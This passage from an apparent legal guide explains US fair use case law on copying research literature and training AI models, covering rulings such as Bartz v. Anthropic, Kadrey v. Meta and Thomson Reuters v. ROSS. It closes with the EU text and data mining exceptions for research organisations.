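Even if the group leaves the video out of the dataset, it could still be liable for downloading it. If the cipher is an access control and the group circumvented it, 500 acts of circumvention would expose the group to between $100,000 and $1.25 million in statutory damages. Courts must cancel these damages for a nonprofit educational institution that proves it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law, but the 2026 rulings made that harder to prove. The mining exemption does not cover the streams. Fair use might cover the copying in the United States, and research exceptions might cover it in some other countries, but neither would easily cover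 publishing 500 complete talks.

The group would do better to sort the talks before downloading any. Some will be available as files on the ACL Anthology. Others will be labelled CC BY on the organisers' own channels, and the organisers can supply the originals. For the rest, the group can email the speakers, which would take a few days for five hundred talks. Most academics can license their own words, unless an employer owns the rights or the speaker has signed a release giving someone else exclusive rights. The email can also ask for a copy of the recording and give the information that the GDPR requires.

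If a speaker refuses or doesn't answer, the group can leave out the transcript and publish the talk's title, date and link. If it has lawful access to the talk, it can also publish facts it extracts, such as a melting point the speaker reported. Before publishing any transcript, it should cut audience questions, because the audience members didn't sign a release and may not have known the microphone was on.

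## Fair use and the copying of research literature before generative AI

Dataset builders in the United States rely on fair use more than on any other copyright exception. In the decades before generative AI, judges worked out how it applies to research literature, first in disputes over photocopied journal articles and then over software that copies whole works to compare or search them.

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists scholarship and research as examples of fair use, but a research purpose alone does not make copying lawful. Courts weigh four factors together, and the person who copied has to prove the defence.

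### How the four factors fall for a research article

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Copying a paper to read it has the same purpose as buying it, while copying ten thousand papers to count how often they mention an alloy has a different one. A nonprofit purpose favors fair use and a commercial one weighs against it, but neither is decisive. The Second Circuit observed in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), which upheld Google's scanning of books for search, that publishers of teaching materials would lose their income if anyone could copy those materials freely for nonprofit education.

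The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, usually favours someone who copies a research article, because the article is published and mostly factual. This factor seldom carries much weight. The Second Circuit pointed out that news reports are factual too, and that nobody seriously thinks this lets others republish them.

The third factor is how much of the work the user takes and how important that part is. Dataset builders normally copy every article in full, which can count against them, but courts ask whether the amount is reasonable for the purpose. They have repeatedly accepted complete copies where the purpose called for them and the copies did not compete with the original.

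The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work, which the Supreme Court in 1985 called the most important of the four. The harm that counts most is substitution, where people take the copy instead of buying the original. Journals rarely pay researchers for their articles, so any loss falls mostly on publishers, who sell subscriptions, single copies and permission to copy. Courts have disagreed about whether a lost permission fee counts as harm.

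### Photocopying articles to read them

Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher, sued the US government because two federal libraries had photocopied articles from four of its journals. The library of the National Institutes of Health copied articles for the institutes' own researchers and filled 85,744 requests in 1970. The National Library of Medicine sent copies to other libraries, and about 12 per cent of its requests came from private or commercial organisations, particularly drug companies. Both libraries normally supplied one copy of one article per request and turned down most requests for more than about fifty pages.

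In *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), the Court of Claims ruled four to three that libraries' photocopying of journal articles was fair use, rejecting a trial judge's finding of infringement. The majority insisted that the ruling rested on all of its reasons together. The libraries were nonprofit institutions serving medical research, they enforced their limits on copying, and research would suffer without the copies. The publisher had also failed to prove any loss, since subscriptions to the four journals at issue had grown between 1958 and 1969. The majority doubted that researchers who could not get a photocopy would subscribe. They might wait for the library's copy, take notes, or do without the article.

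Judge Nichols dissented because he found it hard to call a use fair when the user "adamantly refuses to make any contribution to defray the publisher's cost" (quoted in *Which Would Mean the Libraries Are the Slaveholders?*, a 2011 post on The Laboratorium, a law professor's blog).

*Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* helps dataset builders less than its facts suggest. The Court of Claims was applying a 1909 statute that left it unclear whether photocopying a journal article counted as copying, and it declined to address computer print-outs or similar technology. It also expected the publisher to prove harm, whereas the user now has to prove fair use. The Supreme Court divided equally on the case in 1975, which left the judgment standing but set no precedent for other courts.

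In October 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco for similar copying. The American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers had sued Texaco, whose several hundred researchers routinely photocopied journal articles. The parties agreed to try the case on the files of one scientist, Donald Chickering. According to the Newsletter on Serials Pricing Issues, he had made single copies of eight articles from journals to which Texaco subscribed, and two of the three appeal judges held that this infringed copyright.

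Chickering kept the articles to read and consult, which is what the publishers sold them for, so the court did not consider his use transformative. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, quotes the court's finding that Texaco encouraged its researchers to "multiply available copies while avoiding payment". The factual nature of the articles favoured Texaco, but not by enough for it to win.

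The market evidence hurt Texaco's case most. The publishers could show only a modest loss of subscriptions, but companies could buy permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, an organisation that collects such fees for publishers, and the court counted the unpaid fees as harm. In 1973 the Court of Claims had doubted that Williams & Wilkins had a workable licensing scheme. Texaco agreed to settle in May 1995, according to Stanford's page on the case.

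A company that fills a shared drive with PDFs for its chemists to read is therefore in Texaco's position, even if it calls the drive a dataset.

### Copying whole works for software to read

The later cases concerned copies made for software to process. The company iParadigms runs Turnitin, which checks students' essays for plagiarism by comparing a digital fingerprint of each essay with web pages, journal articles and earlier essays. If the school chooses, Turnitin also stores the essay for future comparisons. Four high-school students sued over the storage at a time when about 7,000 institutions subscribed to Turnitin and their students submitted some 125,000 papers a day.

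In *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, Judge Traxler (2009) held for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a use can be transformative in its function or purpose without changing the work. He called "clearly misguided" the students' argument that storing an essay unaltered adds nothing to it and so cannot be transformative. Turnitin stored the essays to detect copying, and nobody at the company read them. The company's profits did not outweigh this purpose. Traxler accepted that an archived essay might be harder to sell to a student who wanted to cheat, but he held that copyright does not protect against that kind of harm, because Turnitin only reduced demand for such essays and did not supply a replacement.

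HathiTrust is a digital library in which research libraries pooled the scans that Google had made of their books. Anyone could search the full text of the collection, but the results gave only page numbers and the number of times a term appeared, according to the court's opinion in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust*. In 2014 the Second Circuit held that making such a database was "quintessentially transformative". In The Laboratorium's *Google Books Round 86* (2014), a law professor explains why: "Authors write to be read, not to be searched." The libraries had to copy entire books because searches of partial copies could miss places where a term appeared.

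The court also approved giving people with print disabilities access to the texts, as the U.S. Copyright Office records. It did not decide whether the libraries could keep copies for preservation. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2014) reports that the court sent this question back to the trial court to determine whether the plaintiffs were entitled to raise it.

Google scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction, and showed searchers "snippets" of about an eighth of a page. A searcher saw at most three snippets per search term, and Google never displayed about 22 per cent of each book. Researchers working for the authors' lawyers searched for weeks and recovered less than 16 per cent of any book, mostly in scattered pieces.

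Judge Pierre Leval wrote the Google opinion. He had introduced the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article and had ruled against Texaco as a trial judge. In Google, the court held that search and snippets gave the public information about the books without offering a substitute for them. It accepted that authors would lose some sales. For example, a student who searches for "Roosevelt polio" may learn from a snippet that Roosevelt fell ill in 1921 and never buy the biography. Copyright does not compensate the biographer for that lost sale because it does not protect historical facts.

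The ruling has limits that matter to anyone holding a large collection of papers. The judges said the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had let the public read the digitised books. They also accepted that careless storage could defeat a fair use defence, because a leak might destroy the market for the originals. Google satisfied them by keeping its scans on computers isolated from the public internet.

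### From search to text and data mining

Librarians and legal scholars argue from these rulings that text and data mining is fair use. Samberg and Zimmerman, in *Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, a chapter in a guide to library licensing, make the argument for academic research. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to commercial AI. For a collection of research papers, the argument can be put as follows:

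1. Mining software needs a complete copy of each paper, and making a complete copy can be fair where the purpose requires it.
2. The software looks for facts and patterns, which is a different purpose from giving people the papers to read.
3. The public receives only the results, such as word counts or extracted measurements, and no more than fragments of the authors' wording.
4. Such results do not replace the papers, so the mining causes no market harm that copyright recognises.
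5. When a use has a different purpose and replaces no sales, the factual nature of the papers and the amount copied do not tip the balance against it.

If all five premises hold, the mining is fair use. The claim that complete copies can be fair is well supported, because all three courts accepted them.

The claim about purpose is easier to attack when applied to research papers. Google supplied information about books, such as which ones discuss Einstein's theories. Someone who extracts melting points takes information out of the papers, and a chemist might pay for those papers to get the same numbers. The best reply is the Roosevelt example, since copyright does not protect a melting point either. Texaco's scientists also wanted facts, but they got them by reading full copies of the articles. The argument for mining is strongest when people see only the results of the mining.

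The argument fails if the builder publishes the collection, or releases an assistant that displays long passages from it, because the public then receives more than the results. Its supporters accept this. Samberg, Vollmer and Teremi, in *Licensing research content via agreements that authorize uses of artificial intelligence*, say that researchers may share their results only if they do not re-express the works in a way that could supplant the market for the originals.

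In their example from literary studies, a researcher can count words for happiness in twentieth-century novels with a simple program, but probably needs a model trained on examples to find happy characters. They see no legal difference between the two methods, since neither shows readers the novels. That seems right for a classifier. Since 2025, courts have had to decide whether the same reasoning covers models that write text.

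Samberg and colleagues overstate the earlier cases somewhat when they write that these cases confirmed that mining is fair use. The Google ruling comes closest. Google also offered a tool that charts how often a phrase appears in books over the centuries, and the Second Circuit counted this simple kind of mining as part of the transformative purpose of the copying. But the court named only search and snippets in its conclusion on fair use, and none of the three courts had to decide whether someone may extract measurements from journal articles or train a model on them. They also didn't have to consider pirated sources, because libraries had supplied the books from their own collections and the students had submitted their own essays.

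The Authors Guild (2015), a writers' organisation, asked the Supreme Court to review the Google ruling. It argued that federal appeals courts disagreed about what makes a use transformative, with some requiring new expression, meaning or message and others accepting word-for-word copying for a different purpose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, which left the ruling in Google's favour in place without endorsing it.

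### The circularity objection

Suppose a publisher offers mining licences at a set price per article, and a university mines the articles without one. The publisher claims that it has lost the fee. But the university owed the fee only if mining without permission infringes copyright, so a court that counts the fee as market harm assumes part of what it has to decide.

In a footnote to its decision against the publisher Williams & Wilkins, the Court of Claims held that lost royalties cannot measure the harm from copying, because that presumes the publisher had a right to charge them. Without some limit on which royalties count, the market factor would weigh against every copier, since a publisher can always set a price for the use.

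The Texaco majority recognised the problem and tried to limit it. It counted lost licence fees only from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and it considered copying less fair when the copier had a ready way to pay. Judge Jacobs replied in dissent that a market for photocopying licences would develop only if courts rejected fair use in cases like this one. His objection has force. Companies buy such licences partly because they are unsure of the law, and under the majority's rule that uncertainty counts against them. The rule also rewards publishers for setting up a licensing scheme before anyone has decided whether they are entitled to one.

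The HathiTrust court, by contrast, required a copyright holder to show harm that arises "because the secondary use serves as a substitute for the original work", as *Success has many copies* (2014) quotes the opinion. In the Google case, the plaintiffs cited the Copyright Clearance Center, whose licences had helped to defeat Texaco's fair use defence. The Second Circuit answered that those licences let people read substantial parts of books, whereas Google supplied information about the books, which authors have no exclusive right to supply.

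A court following this approach first asks what the user gets from the copy. If the user gets text to read, the copy replaces something the publisher sells, and the unpaid fee is a real loss. Texaco would still lose under this test. If the user gets only facts and patterns, the publisher has lost nothing that copyright entitles it to sell. This approach avoids most of the circularity, but it makes the market factor depend heavily on the purpose of the use.

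A buyer might pay for a mining licence even if the law already allowed mining for free, to get clean files, access to paywalled articles or protection from a lawsuit. Publishers can dispute this, but Sag argues for this reason that licences granting access or avoiding litigation do not prove that a broader market exists.

### Warhol and the test for transformative use

The Supreme Court tightened the test for transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on it. Warhol made more versions without her permission. After Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for $10,000. The foundation argued that Warhol's use was transformative because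 he had given the photograph a new meaning, and many lower courts would have agreed.

By seven votes to two, the Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith. The other three factors were not before it. The majority considered only the use she had challenged, which was licensing a portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine's coverage of him. Goldsmith licensed her own photographs for much the same purpose. A new meaning is relevant but not enough by itself, because a film usually adds meaning to the novel it adapts and still needs the novelist's permission. The majority also treated difference of purpose as a matter of degree that courts must weigh against any commercial motive. A commercial user who copies for much the same purpose as the original needs some further justification.

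The rulings on search and plagiarism detection hold up well under the *Warhol* test because they relied on a different purpose rather than new meaning. The *Warhol* majority cited the Google ruling with approval, and courts have continued to follow *HathiTrust*. Syfert's citation-tracking page, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, lists a 2026 Tenth Circuit decision that cited the case as one where a search tool did not replace the books. *Warhol* also weakens the Authors Guild's argument that copying must produce new expression, since the majority paid more attention to purpose than to artistic change.

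*Warhol* is a bigger problem for builders who reuse a collection. Suppose a university copies chemistry papers to study how authors report uncertainty, and later licenses the collection to a company whose software writes literature reviews. A court would have to judge the company's use separately from the university's. If the software serves the same readers as published review articles, the company's commercial motive would weigh against fair use.

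Sag argues that commercial motive is "essentially irrelevant" in the AI training cases because the use is so transformative. The Second Circuit came close to that view in *Authors Guild v. Google*, where it saw no reason for Google's profit motive to outweigh its highly convincing transformative purpose. After *Warhol*, the argument is safest for tools like Turnitin, which don't provide anything a reader would want from the original work.

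## Court rulings on fair use and AI training since 2025

American courts began ruling in 2025 on whether fair use covers training AI models. Two federal judges in California decided cases about language models within two days of each other, and both found the training itself fair. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a search engine on a competitor's material. As of early December 2026, no appeals court seems to have ruled on a model that writes text.

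| Case | What the defendant copied | What it built | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Millions of books, some bought and many pirated | Claude, a language model | Training fair; keeping a library of pirated books not fair |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Books from shadow libraries | Llama, a language model | Training fair on the evidence before the court |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | 2,243 Westlaw headnotes | A legal search engine that writes nothing | Not fair |

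### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, at least five million of them from Library Genesis, a shadow library. Later it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files from both sources in a permanent digital library and trained its models on sets of books chosen from it.

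Judge William Alsup considered separately whether the training, the scanning and the library were fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" because Claude used the books to learn how to write something different. The authors argued that the models retained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that they did. This did not change his conclusion, because Anthropic ran software that filtered Claude's answers and the authors did not claim that any infringing passage had reached a user. A developer who releases a model's weights for download has no such filter, so this part of the ruling helps open models less.

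The authors also feared that Claude would help people write rival books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing authors. He also rejected their claim for lost training fees, reasoning that copyright does not entitle authors to the market for a transformative use.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that scanning printed books was fair use because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned, and Anthropic did not pass the scans to anyone else. A laboratory that owns bound volumes of a journal could make the same argument.

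Every fair use factor weighed against Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had kept books that it had decided never to use for training, so the training could not justify those copies. Buying a book later did not excuse pirating it, although it might reduce the damages. Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if they trained on it immediately and then deleted it.

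The judge planned a trial over the pirated copies for a large class of copyright owners. US statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement, so Anthropic faced a very large possible award. It settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, and the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

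The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic set no precedent and ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. It covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent whose owners had registered the copyright in time. It did not cover journal articles, so their publishers gave up no claims and received no money.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over Llama. Meta had explored buying licences from publishers before turning to shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same federal district as Alsup, agreed with him that training a language model is highly transformative. People read the books for pleasure or instruction, but use Llama for tasks such as editing an email or writing code.

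The authors argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but no expert could get more than fifty words of any book out of it. They also argued that they had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a training licence. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, as the Court of Claims had rejected Williams & Wilkins' claim for royalties in 1973.

Chhabria thought that a third argument, which he called market dilution, could have won, though the authors had barely made it. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and users then generate new ones in minutes. Even if the new books copy no scenes or sentences from the originals, together they compete for the same readers and reduce the originals' sales. Chhabria held that this harm counts under the fourth factor, and he expected it to vary with the kind of work. Generated books would probably do little damage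 to famous authors' sales, but could keep unknown authors from finding readers.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria considered Judge Alsup's comparison of AI training with teaching schoolchildren inapt, since no child can use what she learned to produce countless competing works. The judges disagreed about whether market harm must come from copied expression. One argument that it must is that a novelist who reads a hundred romances and writes another competes with them without owing anything, because nobody owns the genre. The argument against is that the statute refers broadly to the "effect of the use" on the market for the work, and Meta's use began with making complete copies. A month earlier, the Copyright Office had supported the theory that diluting the market with competing works counts as harm, but no American court had decided a case on it.

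Chhabria ruled for Meta because it had submitted evidence that its training did not reduce the authors' sales, and the authors had submitted almost none in reply. The ruling binds only those thirteen authors. He wrote that they had made the wrong arguments, and he did not declare Meta's training lawful. He expected that developers would need to pay in many cases. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. The file-sharing software it used can upload pieces of a file during the download.

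### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The Third Circuit's decision against ROSS Intelligence was the first by an American appeals court on AI training and fair use (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). ROSS had trained its legal search engine on memos built partly from Westlaw's headnotes. At the June 2026 hearing, ROSS's lawyer warned that the trial judge's ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). The court saw "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in Montgomery-Reeves's words.

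Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote, because the search engine showed them only passages from public judgments. The judges accepted that using headnotes in training was "arguably" a slightly different use, but they considered the purpose of the training. ROSS used the headnotes to build a product that helps people find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best".

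ROSS relied on the Google Books ruling and on cases that let programmers copy software to make other programs work with it. The court answered that Google's search tool did not replace books and might lead people to buy them, whereas ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. The programmers had needed to copy the software to reach parts that copyright does not protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. ROSS's contractors could have written the questions from about ten million free judgments, but ROSS used the headnotes because that was quicker.

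The factual nature of the headnotes helped ROSS slightly. ROSS pointed out that it had copied less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and held that ROSS had taken more than it needed. In a footnote, the judges described how ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw through other people's accounts, which they thought counted against it so far as good faith matters at all in fair use.

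Reports of the ruling differ on whether the court relied on harm to a market for training data. Mills says the decision rested on such a market and quotes the court's remark that licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing" as a market. Brinsa attributes the finding of market harm to ROSS's plan to replace Westlaw. The court may well have accepted both kinds of harm. Thomson Reuters had argued for both in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), and the trial judge had accepted both, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

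Competition nevertheless seems to have mattered more. Summing up the decision at the start of the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves rejects fair use because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute. The case is therefore weak support for a rule that training is unfair wherever someone sells training licences.

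Reading the decision as a ruling on chatbots is just as risky, because the judges stressed that ROSS's product was not generative AI. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect both sides in the pending cases to argue over the judges' reasoning. In one respect, a language model is in a worse position than ROSS's search engine, because it can write text that competes with the works it was trained on.

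For research literature, the closest parallel to ROSS is a company that trains a paper-search engine on the abstracts and subject labels in a publisher's subscription database, then sells the engine to the libraries that subscribe to the database. The company could lose on fair use even if its customers saw only links. A university group that trains a classifier on the same abstracts to find papers on battery safety, and sells nothing, is much further from ROSS.

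### In re OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan is due to decide the largest pending case. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before him, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he allowed 56 friend-of-the-court briefs (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). He does not seem to have ruled by early December.

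The publishers in the case claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the court counted each as a separate work eligible for statutory damages, the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would total about $8.1 billion.

Supporters of the authors and publishers include the Association of American Publishers, the Copyright Alliance and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries. Some briefs are hard to classify. For example, Hendrix lists the law professor Matthew Sag as supporting neither party, but OpenAI quotes him in a blog post of excerpts that favour fair use.

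The United States (2026) filed a statement of interest on 1 September under a law that lets the Justice Department put the government's view to any court. This was apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in an AI training case, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. In the statement, which does not bind Judge Stein, the government argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use and, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), linked the question to national security. It limited its argument to copying "at the training stage" (quoted in Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*), so it took no position on whether a chatbot's answers infringe.

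The judge must follow the Second Circuit, which decided both the Texaco and the Google Books cases. Each side therefore has a favourable precedent that binds him, while the rulings from California and the Third Circuit are only persuasive.

### Patterns, purpose, output and market

The fair use argument in these briefs depends on four claims, all of which opponents dispute: that training extracts patterns rather than expression, that this serves a new purpose, that the model's output does not infringe, and that the market for the originals suffers no harm that copyright law recognises.

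The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that developers copy works to analyse them, not for the works "to be consumed or distributed". The usual objection is that a language model absorbs the value of the writing itself. A program that extracts melting points can ignore an author's prose, but a language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, so it learns from every choice the author made. Sag dismisses the idea of absorbing expressive value as vague. The objection shows that training a chatbot differs from counting words, but not that the model takes something copyright protects, because copyright does not cover style, technique or the usual way to organise a methods section. The objection does succeed for any passage the model has memorised.

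The claim about purpose has been harder to defend since *ROSS*. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that training is not transformative and that *Warhol* undermines many of the older decisions on which OpenAI relies. Much depends on how a court describes the use. Alsup and Chhabria described it as teaching a model to write, which is plainly different from publishing a novel. The Third Circuit described ROSS's use in terms of the resulting product. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and some, such as explaining to a chemist why a battery loses capacity, are close to those of a review article. A court that looks at each use separately, as *Warhol* seems to require, might find the training fair for some products and unfair for others.

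The *Times* says that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word. Sag answers that courts should look at what a model does under realistic conditions. That seems reasonable if a passage appears only when a user has already pasted in most of the article, but the argument is less convincing for assistants that look things up. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, told Stein that the training of ChatGPT's models was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, as Rijo reports. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), which the Copyright Alliance cites, the Second Circuit ruled against a similar service. TVEyes let clients search recorded television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes, and the court held that supplying the clips was not fair use. An assistant that shows long passages from paywalled papers has the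 same weakness, however its developer trained the model.

The claim that there is no recognisable market harm is the most contested of the four, partly because opponents rely on two different harms, one of which is dilution. The government told Stein that Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor was "deeply flawed" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, 2026), partly because people use language models to create new works. Sag argues that dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group, which fits badly with a law that gives each owner rights in particular works. He accepts that indirect substitution may count in some circumstances, for example if a model trained mainly on one author's textbook produces a rival that teaches the same course in the same way.

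The other harm is the loss of licence fees. The Copyright Alliance points to "robust" markets for training licences and cites a long list of deals, including Princeton University Press's AI licensing deal of August 2026. OpenAI's supporters answer that nobody could license everything a model needs. The government argues that a duty to pay would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). This is more a policy argument than one about the market for any particular work. Sag, who agrees with most of the government's statement, makes the practical point better, arguing that companies buy access to concentrated, valuable collections such as Reddit's, but that no market will ever supply licences for trillions of words scattered across the web.

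A few large publishers, however, control many scientific journals, and for decades companies have bought permission to photocopy their articles. If Stein applies the *Texaco* test for which licensing markets count, the test will be a bigger obstacle to OpenAI's use of journal articles than to its use of blog posts. Sag would reply that the publishers are selling access, not the right to train. That reply works for a developer with lawful access to the papers, but not for one who took them from a pirate site.

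### Papers from shadow libraries

Library Genesis holds scientific articles as well as books. In 2017 the journal publisher Elsevier won a $15 million default judgment against it and Sci-Hub, a shadow library for research papers. Developers can download paywalled papers in bulk from such sites in a few days, and judges disagree on how this affects a fair use defence.

Alsup treated acquiring and keeping pirated copies as a separate use that needs its own justification. Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training they were for, so a transformative purpose could justify them. He accepted that the source might still matter, such as if a developer's downloads had helped the pirate sites survive, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of that. Sag agrees with Chhabria that acquisition is not a separate use, and would consider it under the fourth factor as a possible lost sale.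 The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against fair use.

The difference can affect how much a company owes. Suppose a company uses Sci-Hub to download a paper that the publisher sells for $35. Under Sag's approach, the company has perhaps cost the publisher one sale, and a court weighs that loss with everything else relevant to fair use. Under Alsup's, the download itself infringes, whatever the company does with the text afterwards, and the publisher can claim at least $750 in ordinary statutory damages if it registered the article in time.

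Stein has some guidance from *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), a Second Circuit case unrelated to ROSS Intelligence. Critics of a self-improvement course had published extracts from its confidential manual, which they got from a participant who had promised to keep it secret. The court counted their conduct against them but still thought the use was probably fair. Short quotations in a critical article are very different from millions of complete copies, so the case shows little more than that a bad source need not rule out fair use.

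A dataset builder has little reason to risk using shadow-library copies, since university researchers usually have lawful access to the same papers through their library. A developer who inherits a collection that includes shadow-library files should remove them before training.

### The publishers' suits against Meta and Google

In May 2026 Elsevier and other publishers sued Meta, alleging that Llama writes scientific papers that can substitute for the ones Meta copied to train it. In July they also sued Google. Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling on fair use by early December.

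The claim against Meta uses the argument that Chhabria faulted Kadrey and the other authors for neglecting. The argument is probably stronger for some kinds of paper than for others. A language model cannot measure the melting point of a new alloy, so any report it generates of that experiment is either copied or fabricated, and no careful chemist would accept it in place of the original. Review articles, textbook chapters and descriptions of standard methods are much easier to replace. For example, many readers who get an overview of ten years of work on battery electrolytes from a chatbot will never open the published review.

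The publishers would still have to show that the loss comes from something copyright protects. If a chemist stops opening papers because a chatbot tells her the melting points, the publisher has lost a reader because of facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The Second Circuit disregarded this kind of loss in the Google Books case. Falling downloads or cancelled subscriptions would not separate that loss from the harm done by generated reviews, and they might have other causes, such as the growth of free preprints. An economist could compare subjects where chatbots write passable reviews with subjects where they don't, but nobody has yet had to defend such a study in court.

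*ROSS* may offer the publishers an easier route. Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own search products, so ROSS, which copied them, was entering a business Thomson Reuters was already in. Elsevier sells AI research tools built on its literature. If Elsevier can prove that Llama or Google's Gemini answers the same questions for the same customers, it need not show that generated papers are filling the market. Meta can reply that ROSS built a single product to replace Westlaw, whereas scientists account for a small part of Llama's use. This distinction seems fair for the general model, but it would be much weaker for a version that a company adjusts for scientists and sells to university libraries.

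The nature of the works should help Meta and Google, because journal articles are mostly factual. In both California cases this factor favoured the authors, since most of their books were highly expressive. However, Westlaw's headnotes were also mostly factual, and the court still rejected ROSS's fair use defence.

Google's victory over the Authors Guild will not decide its case against the publishers. Unlike the book search, which showed snippets, Gemini answers questions itself, sometimes at the length of an article. Google would have to show that these answers leave readers as much reason to consult the papers as the snippets left them to consult the books.

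## Text and data mining exceptions outside the United States

The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, so a builder there can check most of the conditions before downloading anything. In the United States, a builder who relies on fair use learns for certain whether the copying was lawful only if a judge weighs the four factors. The law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying takes place, wherever the builder and the publisher are based.

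The EU's rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, which each member state had to turn into national law. It defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Extracting melting points from papers plainly fits this definition, but whether training a language model does is still disputed.

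The directive has two mining exceptions because the legislators added the second during negotiations. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*, the European Commission proposed an exception only for research organisations and cultural institutions. The Dutch delegation then suggested an optional exception that would include commercial mining, and the European Parliament made it mandatory. The research exception became Article 3 and the general one Article 4. Article 3 gives the person who mines much more protection.

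### Article 3: research organisations

Article 3 lets research organisations, and institutions such as public libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription, an open-access licence or a freely accessible web page. The exception also covers extraction from databases protected by the EU's separate database right.

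A research organisation is a university, including its library, a research institute or any other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.

A research body does not qualify for Article 3 if a company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. For example, a metallurgy institute could not use the exception if a steelmaker controlled its board and saw its findings six months before anyone else. A university that takes a grant from the same steelmaker and publishes for everyone still could. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanatory passages, expressly allow partnerships with companies and let a university use its partner's software for the mining. The partner does not become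 a research organisation by joining in, so it needs another legal basis for any copies it makes for its own products.

Researchers must store their copies "with an appropriate level of security". They may keep them for further scientific research, including checking results, and the directive sets no deadline for deleting them.

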